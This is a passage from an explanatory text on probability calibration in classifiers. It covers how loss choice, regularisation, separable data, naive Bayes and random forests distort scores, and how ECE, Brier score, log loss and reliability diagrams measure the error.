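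Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, asked whether some other loss could offer both advantages, and proved that none in a broad class of convex losses can. Wherever the score determines η, all the training cases become support vectors. It is possible to compromise, though. One of their examples is a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge:

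φ(v) = ⅓·max(0, 1 − v)² + ⅔·max(0, 1 − v)

For η between 1/4 and 3/4, the balance condition gives a best score of 4η − 2, so we can recover η as (t + 2)/4. Above 3/4 the best score stays at 1, and below 1/4 it stays at −1.

| Loss | Best score at η = 0.6 | Best score at η = 0.95 | Support vectors at η = 0.6 | Support vectors at η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Mixture | 0.4 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
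| Squared hinge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

Whether the compromise is useful depends on the decision. The mail user with a threshold of 0.8 can't tell from a best score of 1 whether to block a message, because with this mixture that score means only that η is at least 0.75. A mixture with more squared hinge recovers a wider range of probabilities. By Bartlett and Tewari's formula, nine parts squared hinge to two parts hinge would recover every probability between 0.05 and 0.95, but only inputs outside that range would then contribute to sparseness.

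Bartlett and Tewari show that sparseness can be regained only if the range of recoverable probabilities shrinks from its outer ends. Giving up just a few probabilities in the middle, far from any threshold that matters, is not enough.

These theorems apply to classifiers that minimise the loss exactly, and need not hold for approximations. Zhu and Hastie (2005), in *Kernel Logistic Regression and the Import Vector Machine*, replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss, which gave them probabilities but made every coefficient nonzero. They then built a smaller classifier by starting with no training cases and repeatedly adding the one that reduced the penalised loss most, until further additions made almost no difference. In a simulation with 200 training cases, this classifier used 19 of them, while a support vector machine used 130 and drew a similar boundary. With 800 training cases,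 it still used only 18. The hinge loss is therefore useful for getting sparseness automatically, but a classifier can be sparse and still give probabilities.

### What the limit leaves out

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a classifier: too little data, too restricted a set of functions to choose from, and minimizing a substitute for the number of mistakes. The best scores derived above isolate the effect of the substitute, so they show what a score would mean without the other two sources of error.

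Limited data can make a flexible classifier badly overconfident. Most training also includes regularisation, an extra penalty on large weights, which pulls scores towards zero. In the proofs that scores approach their best values, this penalty shrinks slowly to zero as the data grow, but in any actual training run it has a fixed strength.

If the model is too simple to give each input its own score, training has to compromise between inputs, and the choice of loss affects which compromise it makes. A message with a margin of −5 adds about 5 to the total under the logistic loss, 6 under the hinge, 36 under the squared hinge and 148 under the exponential. A few such messages can therefore move the boundary a long way when a classifier is trained with the exponential loss, which worsens the fit to all the other messages. Mey and Loog point out that when the model can't represent η, the converted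 scores won't approach the true probabilities even with unlimited data.

### Why real support vector scores still vary

Zhang concludes from the limit that a support vector machine's scores cluster at −1 and +1 and carry no reliable information about probability. Rüping nevertheless recovered fairly good probabilities from such scores. Both findings can hold because a real machine is trained on limited data, so its scores have not reached the limit.

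Even very close to the limit, the scores vary a little. Steinwart describes a kind of paradox in which the scores approach +1 and −1, yet for common kernels hardly any input scores exactly either value. This is because the functions these kernels produce are too smooth to be constant over a region unless they are constant everywhere. Such small differences in score may not be very informative about η.

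Larger differences are more informative, because the loss added by missing the best score depends on η. Raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 1 − η to the average loss, which is 0.05 when η = 0.95 and 0.4 when η = 0.6. Lowering it from 1 to 0 adds 2η − 1, which is 0.9 and 0.2 for the same two values. Where smoothness or regularisation keeps the classifier from scoring exactly 1, scores above 1 therefore add the least loss for nearly certain inputs, and scores below 1 add the least for doubtful ones. This tends to put the inputs in the right order. In the limit, inputs can tie but not reverse order, because, as Bartlett and Tewari note, the best score never falls when η rises.

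A small example shows how regularisation can preserve or spoil the order. Suppose a support vector machine has one weight for each kind of message and no constant, so a message's score is the weight for its kind. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. For a kind of message that makes up a share s of all mail and has η above one half, the score is the smaller of 1 and s(2η − 1)/(2λ).

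| Share of all mail | η | Score with λ = 0.1 | Score with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |

With weak regularisation, all three scores are 1, as in the limit. With stronger regularisation, the scores of the two equally common kinds of message are in the right order and proportional to 2η − 1. But the common, doubtful kind scores higher than the rare, nearly certain kind, because the penalty on its weight is spread over five times as many messages. In a kernel machine, similar inputs affect each other's scores and no formula this simple applies, but the score can still depend on how common an input is as well as on how certain its label is. Platt scaling can correct the scale of such scores, but it cannot move the common, doubtful kind of message below the rare, nearly certain kind.

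## How limited data and wrong assumptions distort the size

Even when the training loss aims at the log-odds, limited data and wrong assumptions can make the scores far too large or too small.

### Training data without exceptions

Suppose a mail filter has a single feature x, which is 1 if a message contains "winner" and −1 if it doesn't. The score is w·x, so the weight w is the only parameter to learn. If 90% of messages with the word are spam and 90% of messages without it are legitimate, the correct weight is log 9, or about 2.2.

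The filter learns from ten messages. The five with the word all happen to be spam, and the five without it all happen to be legitimate. A sample of ten with no exceptions is fairly likely, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Every training message now has margin w, and the average logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−w)). Increasing w always lowers this loss, so no finite weight minimizes it. The same happens with any number of features if the training data are separable, meaning that some weights put every training case on the right side of the boundary. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss every time.

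The weight that the user ends up with depends on when training stops. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the filter starts at w = 0 with a step size of 1, each step adds σ(−w) to the weight:

| Steps | Weight w | Probability of spam given "winner" | Training loss | Expected loss on new mail |
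|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.906 | 0.099 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.92 |

Training passes the correct weight at about the tenth step and continues. The filter's labels stay the same throughout, and 10% of them are wrong on new mail. After 1,000 steps, the filter's probabilities are about as bad as giving every message a 50% chance of being spam, which has a log loss of log 2, or 0.69.

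Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 (log 10) to the weight. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this pattern is general. On separable data, the weights after t steps are approximately ŵ·log t, where ŵ is the solution of a support vector machine that separates the same data with the widest gap. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as margins grow, so late in training almost all of the remaining gradient comes from the support vectors, the cases nearest the boundary. If training runs long enough, logistic regression therefore approaches the boundary of a support vector machine, while its scores never stop growing.

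The boundary settles slowly because the error in the direction of the weights usually falls only as 1/log t after t training steps, while the training loss falls roughly as 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them. The rotation may improve the labels even as the growing length makes the probabilities worse. Soudry and colleagues saw both effects in a neural network for images, whose loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They therefore recommend using the held-out error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. This is good advice if only the labels are needed, but the rising loss matters to anyone who uses the probabilities.

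### Stopping early or penalising large weights

A penalty on large weights also keeps the score finite. If training minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)·w², the filter's weight settles where σ(−w) = λw:

| Penalty strength λ | Weight w | Probability of spam given "winner" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |

The score equals the correct answer of 0.90 when λ is about 0.046. Nobody could work out this value from the ten training messages, because they would look the same if 99.9% of messages with the word were spam. The size of the score therefore depends on λ, which the user has to choose with the help of other data.

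Early stopping and penalising the weights are related remedies. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares stopping after t steps of size η with a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt). It proves that the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised weights, and that the two directions differ by at most 45 degrees. In the toy filter, ten steps give a weight of 2.3 and the matching penalty gives 1.6.

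Wu and colleagues focused on classifiers with more features than training cases. In their setting, such data are almost always separable, however much the classes actually overlap. They assumed normally distributed features and true log-odds that are linear in those features. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but if it continues indefinitely, the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Their stopping rule uses the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result proves that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

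### Too many features for the data

Separable data are an extreme case. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when cases far outnumber features, the classes overlap and the true log-odds are linear.

Training never finds exactly the right weights, so each score is the true log-odds plus an error. Suppose the true log-odds vary from case to case with variance 4, the errors vary independently with variance 0.56, and both are normally distributed around zero. Cases that score 3 tend to have positive errors, so their true log-odds average only 3 × 4/4.56, or 2.63. The logistic function converts a score of 3 to a probability of 0.95, and log-odds of 2.63 to a probability of 0.93.

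The actual frequency is lower still, at 0.92, because the true log-odds of these cases are spread around 2.63 and the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. A case one unit above the average raises the frequency less than a case one unit below lowers it.

In Bai and colleagues' theorem, the features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and the label is +1 with probability σ(w*·x), where w* is the vector of true weights. Logistic regression without a penalty learns d weights from n cases. Both d and n grow without limit, while d/n approaches a constant that must be small enough. The theorem states that for every p between 0.5 and 1, among the cases to which the classifier gives probability p, the frequency of positives is lower than p by an amount that approaches a positive constant. For p below 0.5, the frequency is higher than p, again by an amount that approaches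 a positive constant.

For small κ, the gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so a hospital that predicts a disease from 20 measurements would have a gap about ten times as large with 400 patients as with 4,000.

The result depends on the number of features, d, growing with the number of cases, n. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical statistics predicts that the gap at a given p is about as likely to be negative as positive and shrinks as 1/√n. Bai and colleagues argue that their regime is more realistic. Their simulations support this, because the results matched the theory almost exactly with only 100 features. They generated five data sets for each ratio d/n they tried, from 0.01 (10,000 cases) to 0.25 (400 cases). Logistic regression was overconfident at every ratio, and more so at higher ones.

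They also trained logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs from five classes, with 3,072 pixel values each, and it was again overconfident. To test whether this was because a linear model was wrong for photographs, they replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model's own probabilities. This made a linear model correct by construction, but logistic regression trained on the new labels was even more overconfident.

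Overconfidence is not inevitable, however. Bai and colleagues extended the theorem to other curves that turn the weighted sum z = w*·x into a probability, each with a loss to match. Wherever the curve bends downwards above p = 0.5, as the logistic curve does everywhere, the classifier is overconfident if κ is small enough. To reverse the effect, they needed a curve that bends sufficiently upwards just above zero. Their example is essentially

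½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π

with 0 below that range and 1 above it. With an upward bend, spreading out the true values of z raises the average probability instead of lowering it. Even so, the classifier was underconfident only for probabilities between 0.5 and 0.51. No curve of this kind can produce underconfidence at every level, because a curve that rises towards 1 without passing it must bend downwards somewhere.

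### How strong should the penalty be?

The theorem covers only unpenalized logistic regression, which is rare in practice, as Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*. They analysed a similar problem with a penalty on the squared weights. A weak penalty left the classifier overconfident, and a strong one made it underconfident.

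In one example with very noisy labels, the training data were separable whenever there were fewer than about 2.4 cases per feature. Without any real penalty on large weights, the weights then grow without limit, and almost every case gets a probability near 0 or 1. Only cases practically on the boundary still get 0.75, and about half of these are positive.

Users normally choose the strength of the penalty by trying several values on held-out cases. Clarté and colleagues compared choosing the value with the lowest error rate and choosing the value with the lowest log loss. Both gave nearly the same error rate on new cases. Choosing by log loss usually gave much less overconfidence, and with few cases it produced slight underconfidence. With many cases and noisy labels, however, it did worse than choosing by error rate. Better calibration didn't always mean better probabilities for individual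 cases. Among cases given 0.75, the best probabilities computable from the same data varied more when the penalty was chosen by log loss.

A simple model in Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explains why one penalty may not be best for every purpose. Each class is equally common and its features follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for both classes and centres on opposite sides of zero. The authors define two quantities:

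- The expertise level is the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations of the score within a class.
- The confidence level is that standard deviation itself.

The classifier is calibrated when its confidence level equals its expertise level. For example, suppose the average scores are −2 and +2 and the standard deviation is 2. The gap of 4 is two standard deviations, so both levels are 2 and the probabilities are right. Doubling the weights leaves the expertise level at 2 but raises the confidence level to 4, twice what it should be.

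A penalty changes both the length and the direction of the weights. Berta and colleagues show that the penalty strength that best separates the classes generally differs from the one that calibrates best. They recommend training for separation and correcting the probabilities afterwards, because a calibration map can rescale the scores but can't improve the direction of the weights.

### Evidence counted twice

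Naive Bayes distorts scores because of an assumption, not a shortage of data. It is a classifier that looks up how much more common each feature is in spam than in legitimate mail, a number called the likelihood ratio, and multiplies the ratios together. Multiplying is correct if the features are independent within each class. On the log-odds scale, the score is a sum:

f(x) = log(prior odds) + log(ratio for feature 1) + log(ratio for feature 2) + …

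Suppose half of all mail is spam and "winner" is three times as common in spam. A message containing "winner" then has three-to-one odds of being spam, a probability of 0.75. If "prize", "claim", "lottery" and "congratulations" appear in exactly the same messages as "winner", they add no information. But naive Bayes still multiplies five ratios of 3 to get odds of 243 to one, a probability of 0.996. This raises the score from 1.1 to 5.5.

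More data wouldn't correct this error, because each of the five ratios really is 3. Logistic regression avoids it by fitting all the weights together. With enough data, the five weights would add up to log 3, the same as a single weight for "winner".

If every piece of evidence appeared five times, dividing all the scores by five would correct them. Usually only some features overlap, and then the error can also change the label. Suppose the message also contains "meeting", which is nine times as common in legitimate mail and independent of the other words within each class. The correct odds of spam are 3/9, a probability of 0.25. Naive Bayes calculates odds of 243/9, or 27, and labels the message spam with a probability of 0.96.

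*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) attributes naive Bayes's tendency to push probabilities towards 0 and 1 to its unrealistic assumption that features are independent. A scikit-learn example shows the effect on data with two redundant features. Dependence can occasionally have the opposite effect. If two words are harmless separately but suspicious together, naive Bayes doesn't count the extra evidence from the pair, so its score is too small.

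### Averages that cannot reach the ends

A decision tree classifies a message by applying a series of tests to its features. Bagging trains many trees on different random samples of the training data and averages their outputs. A random forest also limits the choice of each test to a random selection of the features, which makes the trees differ more. The average already lies between 0 and 1, so its distance from 0.5 replaces the magnitude.

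If a message is certain to be spam, and 95% of the trees in a random forest give it a probability of 1 while the rest give it 0.4, the average is 0.97. No tree can give a probability above 1 to offset the low ones, so every error pulls the average down. For a message whose true probability is 0.5, errors can go either way and may cancel. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana use this argument to explain why bagged trees and random forests can have difficulty making predictions near 0 and 1. Adding more trees of the same kind doesn't help, because the spam message's average only settles closer to 0.97.

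The more the trees disagree, the further the average stays from the ends. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) compares two random forests trained on data from which the researchers had removed many cases of the common class. The study corrected the probabilities for this afterwards:

| Features considered at each question | Highest probability before correction | Highest probability after correction |
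|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.984 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.373 |

The correction divides the odds by about 33 in both forests. It turns a difference of 0.03 near the top of the scale into a difference of 0.28, which is enough to change many decisions.

In practice the averaging effect may be small, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana themselves found bagged trees well calibrated. For random forests, *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) cites two studies that found good probabilities and two that found room for improvement.

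One possible reason for the disagreement is that some forests average votes instead of probabilities. Suppose 70% of one kind of message is spam, and each tree votes with the majority of five such messages. The majority is spam 84% of the time, so the forest's output averages about 0.84, which is too high. If each tree relies on a single message, the average is 0.70, which is correct.

### Which errors more data removes

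More data fixes the toy filter's runaway weight, because exceptions soon appear. The chance of seeing none in fifty messages is only 0.5%. But people who collect more data often add features too, and the benefit then depends on the number of cases per feature.

More data also can't correct a curve of the wrong shape. Clarté and colleagues generated labels from a curve slightly different from the logistic one. Even with very many cases, a predicted probability of 0.75 was still about 0.001 too high. That error is negligible, unlike the one from five redundant words.

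| Cause | Usual effect on the score | Does more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separable training data | Inflates it | Yes, if the classes overlap and features don't multiply too |
| Many features per case, no penalty | Inflates it | Yes, as the number of cases per feature grows |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Shrinks it | Only if the penalty on the average loss becomes weaker |
| Redundant features in naive Bayes | Inflates it | No |
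| Averaging the probabilities of trees | Shrinks it near the ends | Only as far as the trees come to agree |

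## How the error is measured, and what it looks like in classical classifiers

To check a classifier for any of these distortions, we need enough fresh labelled cases to form groups. The usual methods group cases with similar predicted probabilities and compare each group's average probability with how often the label was positive.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana use the standard recipe:

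1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width, and put each case in the bin that contains its predicted probability.
2. For each bin, calculate the average predicted probability and the fraction of cases that are positive.
3. Plot one point per bin, with the average probability on the horizontal axis and the fraction on the vertical axis.
4. Compare the points with the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

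If a point lies below the diagonal, positives are rarer than the classifier's probabilities suggest. This is overconfidence on the right half of the diagram but underconfidence on the left half, where the true frequency is even closer to 0 than the predicted probability. An underconfident classifier's points therefore lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, forming an S-shape, while an overconfident classifier's points form an inverted S.

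A common variant plots accuracy against confidence. Confidence is the probability of the label the classifier chose, which is at least 0.5 when there are two classes, and accuracy is the share of those labels that were right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. But spam probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 both become a confidence of 0.95, so an error among legitimate messages can hide an opposite error among spam.

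Suppose a mail filter makes 100 predictions. Sixty of them have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.70. The first group's point lies well below the diagonal, and the second group's lies slightly above it.

If the filter were calibrated, about 57 of the 60 confident predictions would be right, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Only 48 were right, a shortfall too large to be chance, so the filter is overconfident on these predictions. Of the other 40, 28 were right. The expected number was about 26, with a standard deviation of 3, so that gap could easily be chance.

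Some reliability diagrams show how far the points could stray by chance even if the classifier's probabilities were correct. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, resample the existing predictions, generate labels as if every probability were correct, and recalculate the points. They repeat this 1,000 times and draw a bar in each bin from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Points outside these "consistency bars" are hard to explain by chance.

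### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n)·|accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

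The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, so the filter's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. Overconfidence accounts for 0.09 of this and underconfidence for 0.02, but the total alone doesn't show the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the two parts separately.

ECE can mean either the true average gap, with the frequency taken separately at every exact probability the classifier produces, or the value computed from bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer to read the E in the second as "estimated". Most of the trouble with ECE comes from the difference between the true gap and the binned value.

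### Brier score and log loss

We can also score each probability p directly, without bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. This is the mean squared error from Rüping's comparison. Log loss is the average of −log p for positive cases and −log(1 − p) for negative ones.

Both are proper scoring rules. Consider messages of which a fraction η are spam, and give them all the probability p. Their average Brier score is

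η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term doesn't depend on p, so p = η is the best choice. This isn't generally true for the plain absolute error |p − y|. If 70% of the messages are spam, the average absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so minimizing it exaggerates the probability of spam.

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. A legitimate message with a spam probability of 0.98 adds 0.96 to the Brier total and 3.9 to the log loss total. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, while the log loss penalty is 9.2. At exactly 1, the log loss penalty is infinite, and a single such message makes the average log loss for the whole test set infinite.

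A good score requires more than calibration. Let c be the fraction of positives among all cases that receive the same probability p. The expected Brier score then splits into three averages:

E(p − c)² + E(c − η)² + E η(1 − η)

The first is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, the loss from giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. The third is irreducible noise, which remains even if p = η for every case. Nobody observes η, so test data alone can't separate the last two, and many authors call their sum the refinement error. As Berta and colleagues explain, Bröcker proved in 2009 that every proper score splits into a calibration error and a remainder.

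Suppose that two kinds of message are equally common, and that 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second are spam. Overall, 60% of mail is spam. We can compare three filters:

| Filter | Probabilities for the two kinds | Calibration error | Refinement error | Noise | Brier score | Log loss | True ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90, 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.47 | 0 |
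| Correct log-odds, doubled | 0.99, 0.16 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Always the base rate | 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.67 | 0 |

The calibrated base-rate filter has a better ECE than the doubled filter, even though it labels everything as spam and the doubled filter labels both kinds of message as well as any filter could. The doubled filter does far better on both proper scores.

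Researchers can fall into this trap with real classifiers. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took a widely used image classifier with 1,000 classes and replaced every confidence with the same number, its average accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They tested the result on 40,000 others and compared it with temperature scaling, a popular calibration map. All figures are multiplied by 100:

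| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 85.14 | 9.42 | 22.73 | 65.35 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 21.95 | 56.83 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 27.51 | 144.66 |

Anyone who saw only accuracy and ECE would conclude that the constant was by far the best method, although it no longer distinguishes a clear photograph from an unrecognizable one. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported little beyond these two measures. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which other researchers have since confirmed.

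In *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on combining classifiers, one method came second on every other measure but was among the worst on expected calibration error (ECE).

### What goes wrong with bins

Even as a measure of calibration alone, binned ECE has three faults.

Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin offset each other. If we put all 100 predictions of the mail filter into one bin, the average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy 0.76, so the ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.07. Errors can also cancel completely. Suppose that half the cases in a bin have a predicted probability of 0.71 and are all positive, while the other half have a predicted probability of 0.79 and only half of them are positive. The average probability and the share of positives are both 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, yet every probability is wrong by 0.29. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019)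 proves that binning never increases the true calibration error. With fixed bins and plenty of data, the ECE is therefore either right or too low, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that this could make an unsafe system look better than it is.

With little data, the bias usually goes the other way, and ECE overstates the error. It adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations accumulate instead of averaging out. Even if the filter's confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 were exactly right, 100 predictions would give an average ECE of about 0.04. Using more bins makes this worse. If 1,000 predictions all have accurate probabilities close to 0.8, the ECE averages about 0.03 with ten equally full bins and about 0.06 with forty. With one case per bin, every frequency is 0 or 1 and the ECE averages 0.32. Prati and Johari note a similar problem with the Brier score, whose calibration term takes up the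 whole score if no two cases share a probability and the cases aren't grouped.

The third fault, which follows from the first two, is that the result depends on the bins. Using few bins hides errors, and using many adds noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size but also depends on the true error, which is the quantity being measured. In their simulations of classifiers with realistic scores and known calibration, binned ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated classifiers. In another simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

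How much the choice of bins matters depends on how much the methods differ. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports one model's ECE with 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and with 10 bins holding equal numbers of cases. The ECE was between 0.133 and 0.156 for the original confidences and between 0.065 and 0.091 after temperature scaling, and no choice of bins changed the order of the methods. The order can change when the differences are smaller. Roelofs and colleagues tested which of three calibration maps worked best for each of ten image classifiers. Binned ECE agreed with their reference answer, which came from fitted curves, for only three of the ten.

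Comparing two classifiers by ECE is also risky because the bias of the estimate may differ between them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example in which the two classes are perfectly separable and equally common. One classifier gives every case the correct probability of 0 or 1, and another always gives 0.5. Both are calibrated, but with a single bin and a single test case, the first has an estimated error of 0 and the second 0.5. They suggest instead estimating how often a calibrated classifier with the same predictions would produce an error at least as large as the observed one. By that test, the classifier with the smaller ECE is sometimes the one we should call miscalibrated.

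### Can a better estimator solve the problem?

No estimator of calibration error is accurate for every classifier. Suppose a classifier's probabilities all lie close to 0.5, and an even tenth decimal always means spam while an odd one always means legitimate mail. Half the messages are spam, so any reliability diagram looks fine. Yet at each exact probability the frequency of spam is 0 or 1, and the true squared error is about 0.25. In a sample where no probability occurs twice, this classifier is practically impossible to tell from a calibrated one, whose error is 0. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of the two. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the general theorem, in which the minimum error of the estimate doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

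Real classifiers rarely behave like this, so the newer estimators assume that frequencies change fairly smoothly or never fall as the probability rises. They differ in how they use the assumption:

- The sweep estimator of Roelofs and colleagues keeps the bins but gives each the same number of cases. It adds bins for as long as the frequency still rises from each bin to the next. It agreed with their reference answer for seven of the ten image classifiers.
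- Debiased estimators calculate how much of each gap chance would produce and subtract it.
- Kernel estimators replace bins with a weighted average over nearby probabilities. SmoothECE, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes, smooths the errors y − p instead of the labels. The user of a kernel estimator has to choose a width for the smoothing, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes, although SmoothECE has an automatic rule for this.
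- Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE sorts the cases by probability, multiplies each case's error y − p by that of the next case, and averages the products.

The last method, rankECE, needs no bins or widths. If the probabilities are right, the errors of two neighbours are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If the classifier gives 0.95 where the frequency is 0.80, both errors average −0.15 and their product averages 0.0225, the square of the gap. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls only slightly short unless the gap between probability and frequency fluctuates wildly.

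In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues fit a calibration map to part of the test data, measure how much it improves the score on the rest, and treat the improvement as the calibration error. An imperfect map recovers only part of the error, so the estimate is too low on average. To compare estimators, they took the predictions of 176 real binary classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities. For the average absolute gap, most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and measuring were too high on 69% to 98% of the data sets, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of Berta and colleagues' estimator. But ordinary ECE with 15 bins holding equal numbers of cases was about as accurate on this measure as their default estimator, so a simple change to the bins may improve accuracy as much as a new method.

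Smoothing isn't always better. Of the seven estimators Roelofs and colleagues compared in simulations, an older kernel estimator had the largest bias when the classifiers were realistically miscalibrated and the smallest when they were perfectly calibrated.

Another objection is that even the true ECE can change greatly when the probabilities barely change. If half of all mail is spam, a filter that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If its probabilities change to 0.501 for spam and 0.499 for legitimate mail, the ECE becomes 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes measuring how far the probabilities are from those of the nearest calibrated predictor. Here that distance is at most 0.001, in line with how little the probabilities changed.

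### A diagram without fixed bins

The choice of bins affects the reliability diagram as well as the measured error. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram has a sharp spike with no plausible meaning at a probability of about 0.25.

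Their alternative, the CORP diagram, assumes only that the frequency of positives never falls as the predicted probability rises. It starts with the cases in order of probability, each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher fraction of positives than the next, the two merge, so the data determine the bins. For outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third cases merge and the fitted frequencies are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. For rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the method put all probabilities from 17% to 38% in one group, where it rained on 12.5% of days, and those from 40% to 81% in another, where it rained on 48%.

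The same fit splits any proper score. The calibration error is the amount by which the score improves when the fitted frequencies replace the original probabilities. For the Brier scores at Niamey, this gives:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.200 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.212 |
| European Centre, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.214 |
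| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.189 |
| Always the base rate | 0.244 | 0 | 0.244 |

The European Centre's raw forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast. They still separated wet days from dry ones better than past rainfall did, and correcting their probabilities would make that advantage show in the score. But the fit uses only 86 days, so it follows some of the noise, which makes the calibration errors look too large and the remainders too small.

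### What researchers recommend

Most of the advice is about which measures to report together. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score alongside ECE and choosing a calibration measure that matches that score. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on turning groups of decision trees into readable rules, supports this with an example. The readable method with the lowest ECE had an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.72, while RCProb's own method had 0.91 and 0.86. The first method's confidence matched its accuracy, but it was wrong more often, and its Brier score and log loss were much worse.

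In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing calibration maps by how much each one changes a proper score. A map uses only the classifier's output, so it can't reduce the refinement error, and any improvement in the expected score must come from a lower calibration error. The score also penalizes a map that blurs useful distinctions. They prefer the Brier score because log loss can be infinite, and they report ECE only as a diagnostic. They also note that researchers don't consider any estimator of calibration error fully satisfactory.

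This argument works only when the underlying classifier is the same. If the classifiers differ, a lower Brier score may come from better refinement, so calibration must still be checked directly. For this, *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurance pricing, recommends the merging method of the CORP diagram. It warns against trusting the ends of the curve, where a group may consist of a single case. For binned ECE, Roelofs and colleagues advise using bins with equal numbers of cases and either the sweep or the debiased estimator. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used the sweep estimator, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used kernel-smoothed diagrams.

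### Ten learning methods on eight problems

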